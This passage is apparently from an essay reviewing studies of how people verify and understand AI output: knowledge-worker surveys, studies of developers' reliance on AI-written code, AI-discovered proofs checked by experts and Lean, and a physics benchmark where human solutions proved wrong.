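*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) did find a link in a survey of 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 times they had used AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. This result may differ from Pyae's because Pyae asked about trust in chatbots generally, whereas Lee, Sarkar and colleagues asked about confidence in the AI for a particular task.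 A single rating of general trust can't show that someone trusts a chatbot to summarize a meeting but not to calculate a tax bill.

The link with confidence in the AI could be a sign of over-reliance, but it could equally mean that people sensibly spend less effort checking tasks the AI does well. The link with self-confidence fits the idea that people who understand a subject are more willing to question an answer about it. But the study measured self-confidence and reported critical thinking, not how well people understood the subject or how many errors they caught.

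### Using AI only where one can check it

In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026), 13 interns and junior software developers in Brazil described how they decide when to use AI. Being able to check the result mattered most to them, more than the deadline or the complexity of the task. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do." They tended to give AI web page layouts and routine data operations, and kept business rules and decisions about a system's overall design for themselves.

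If people followed this rule strictly, they would rarely over-rely on AI, because they would only accept answers they were equipped to judge. Two interviewees described breaking it. One used AI to connect a program to Google Maps without knowing the subject, and still felt uneasy after a colleague reviewed the code. The other let AI write a rule for a financial project that the developer did not fully understand. The client noticed an error, and the team had to undo the work.

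The rule also requires people to know what they understand, and the illusion of understanding makes that difficult. The developers may have misjudged their own habits in a similar way. Nearly all of them said that AI makes people dependent, and nearly all denied that it had happened to them. One developer, who said that colleagues had become "hostage to a prompt", described their own use of AI as explaining and learning. They may all have been right about themselves, but Bastos and Ribeiro warn that people may describe their own behavior as more rational than an observer would.

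In 12 of the 13 interviews, these developers said they no longer asked senior colleagues how to write something, because they now asked the AI. They still asked whether their work followed the company's rules. Senior developers can tell from a basic question that a junior one has missed something, so without those questions, gaps in understanding may stay hidden for longer. The researchers suggest that mentors ask about the basics themselves, which is close to what clinicians do in teach-back.

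### Developers who cannot explain their code

The developers surveyed in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) seem to follow such a rule less strictly. Of 116 developers in Bangladesh, 93.1% said an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they did not understand, and 99.1% said they had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. These figures sound worse than they are, because a single occasion was enough to count. The developers' reading habits are more telling. Only 25% said they read every line before running AI-written code, while 44.8% read it but expect to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skim it or run it immediately.

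Developers who said they read more carefully also reported accepting faulty code less often (a correlation of −0.53). This could overstate the benefit of careful reading, because people who are conscientious, or like to seem so, might give both answers whatever they actually do. It could also understate the benefit, because people who barely read their code may never discover some of its bugs. The most common check, reported by 73.3%, was to run the code and look at the output, which conversation logs usually wouldn't show.

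The researchers also watched 14 developers, recruited separately, as they built a small web application with their own AI tools in sessions of 45 to 60 minutes. Midway through, each had to explain, fix or change part of what they had just made. Three who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file. Three others could not find it, and two of them had checked their work almost entirely by looking at the running application, without reading the code.

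Developers could also understand code they had not written themselves. Two had typed hardly any of theirs but were just as fast, because their teams gave the AI a file of instructions that made it organize code in a way the developers already knew. This is similar to bringing a mental model to an answer instead of building one from it. It may be an easier way to understand code than explaining every piece, at least for people who work on similar programs every day.

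Latif and colleagues say that understanding depended on writing the code or sharing its conventions, not on seniority. Their list of participants makes this doubtful, because all three developers who could not find the code were among the five juniors. One junior who had written the critical code did find it, so authorship may well matter too. With 14 people who chose their own way of working, the study can't separate the effect of authorship from that of seniority.

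One of the three stopped the AI partway through when its reasoning went wrong, but later could not find a small bug in the finished code. Although this is only one person, it shows that someone can follow a model's stated reasoning well enough to object to it and still be unable to fix the result.

Another developer doubted some code but accepted it, planning to fix any bugs later. AI coding tools often charge by the token, and the developer explained, "If I abandon this output, all the tokens will be wasted." The obstacle to correction was the cost of starting again, not a lack of understanding or too much trust. Explaining the code would have confirmed the developer's doubt without lowering that cost.

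### When experts read a model's proof

A developer can find out that a program works by running it, without understanding it. Mathematicians have a stricter check in proof assistants such as Lean, which verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. In November 2026, a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture is, roughly, that for yes-or-no questions, a quantum computer cannot manage with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer on most random inputs. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who co-proposed the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have also gone through it and understood it.

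The certificate shows that the proof is correct, whether or not anyone can explain it. Somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement Lean checked is the conjecture people care about. That takes a good grasp of what the answer says but not of why it is true, so content understanding has two separate parts. The same is true of the disease test. A user who enters the right sum into a calculator can confirm the 9% without being able to say why it is so low. But a user who thinks the test's detection rate is the answer won't know which sum to enter.

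Understanding why a proof works lets people do more with it. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, which disproves two long-standing assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. One problem is deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. Computer scientists had assumed that the time this takes must grow about as fast as *n*². The paper reduces this to *n*^1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that saves about 1% of the time, so the result matters only for theory.

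An internal Anthropic model had found the proof, and Vassilevska Williams explained in a note that the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. Extending work without help is one of the more demanding tests of comprehension, since someone who could only restate a proof would find it hard to strengthen. But both researchers were already experts on such problems, so most of the knowledge they needed probably came from years of work rather than from reading the model's version. The proof was also correct, so the case does not show whether their understanding would have exposed an error.

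For some mathematicians, understanding is the purpose of a proof and not just a way to check it. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. By that standard, a correct proof that nobody understands falls short of the goal. They also argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

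How far this argument extends depends on what the user wants. A patient who asks about a test result mostly needs the right figure, which a reliable check can supply. A medical student who asks the same question is also supposed to learn how to interpret future results.

Experts can also be wrong when they disagree with a model. Chandra and colleagues' *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer on 49. Several of its answers were first counted as wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in the human solutions. If the physicists had insisted on their own answers and the model had changed its answers to match, right answers would have been replaced with wrong ones.

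This becomes more likely as models improve. Suppose an expert gets 5 calculations in 100 wrong, a model gets 2 in 100 wrong, and their mistakes are independent. Only the expert is wrong on 4.9% of calculations (0.05 × 0.98), and only the model is wrong on 1.9% (0.02 × 0.95). So when exactly one of them is wrong, it is the expert about 72% of the time. An expert who knew only these odds should usually defer to the model, and would then accept its mistakes too. An expert who understands both calculations can look for the step where they differ and work out which is right.
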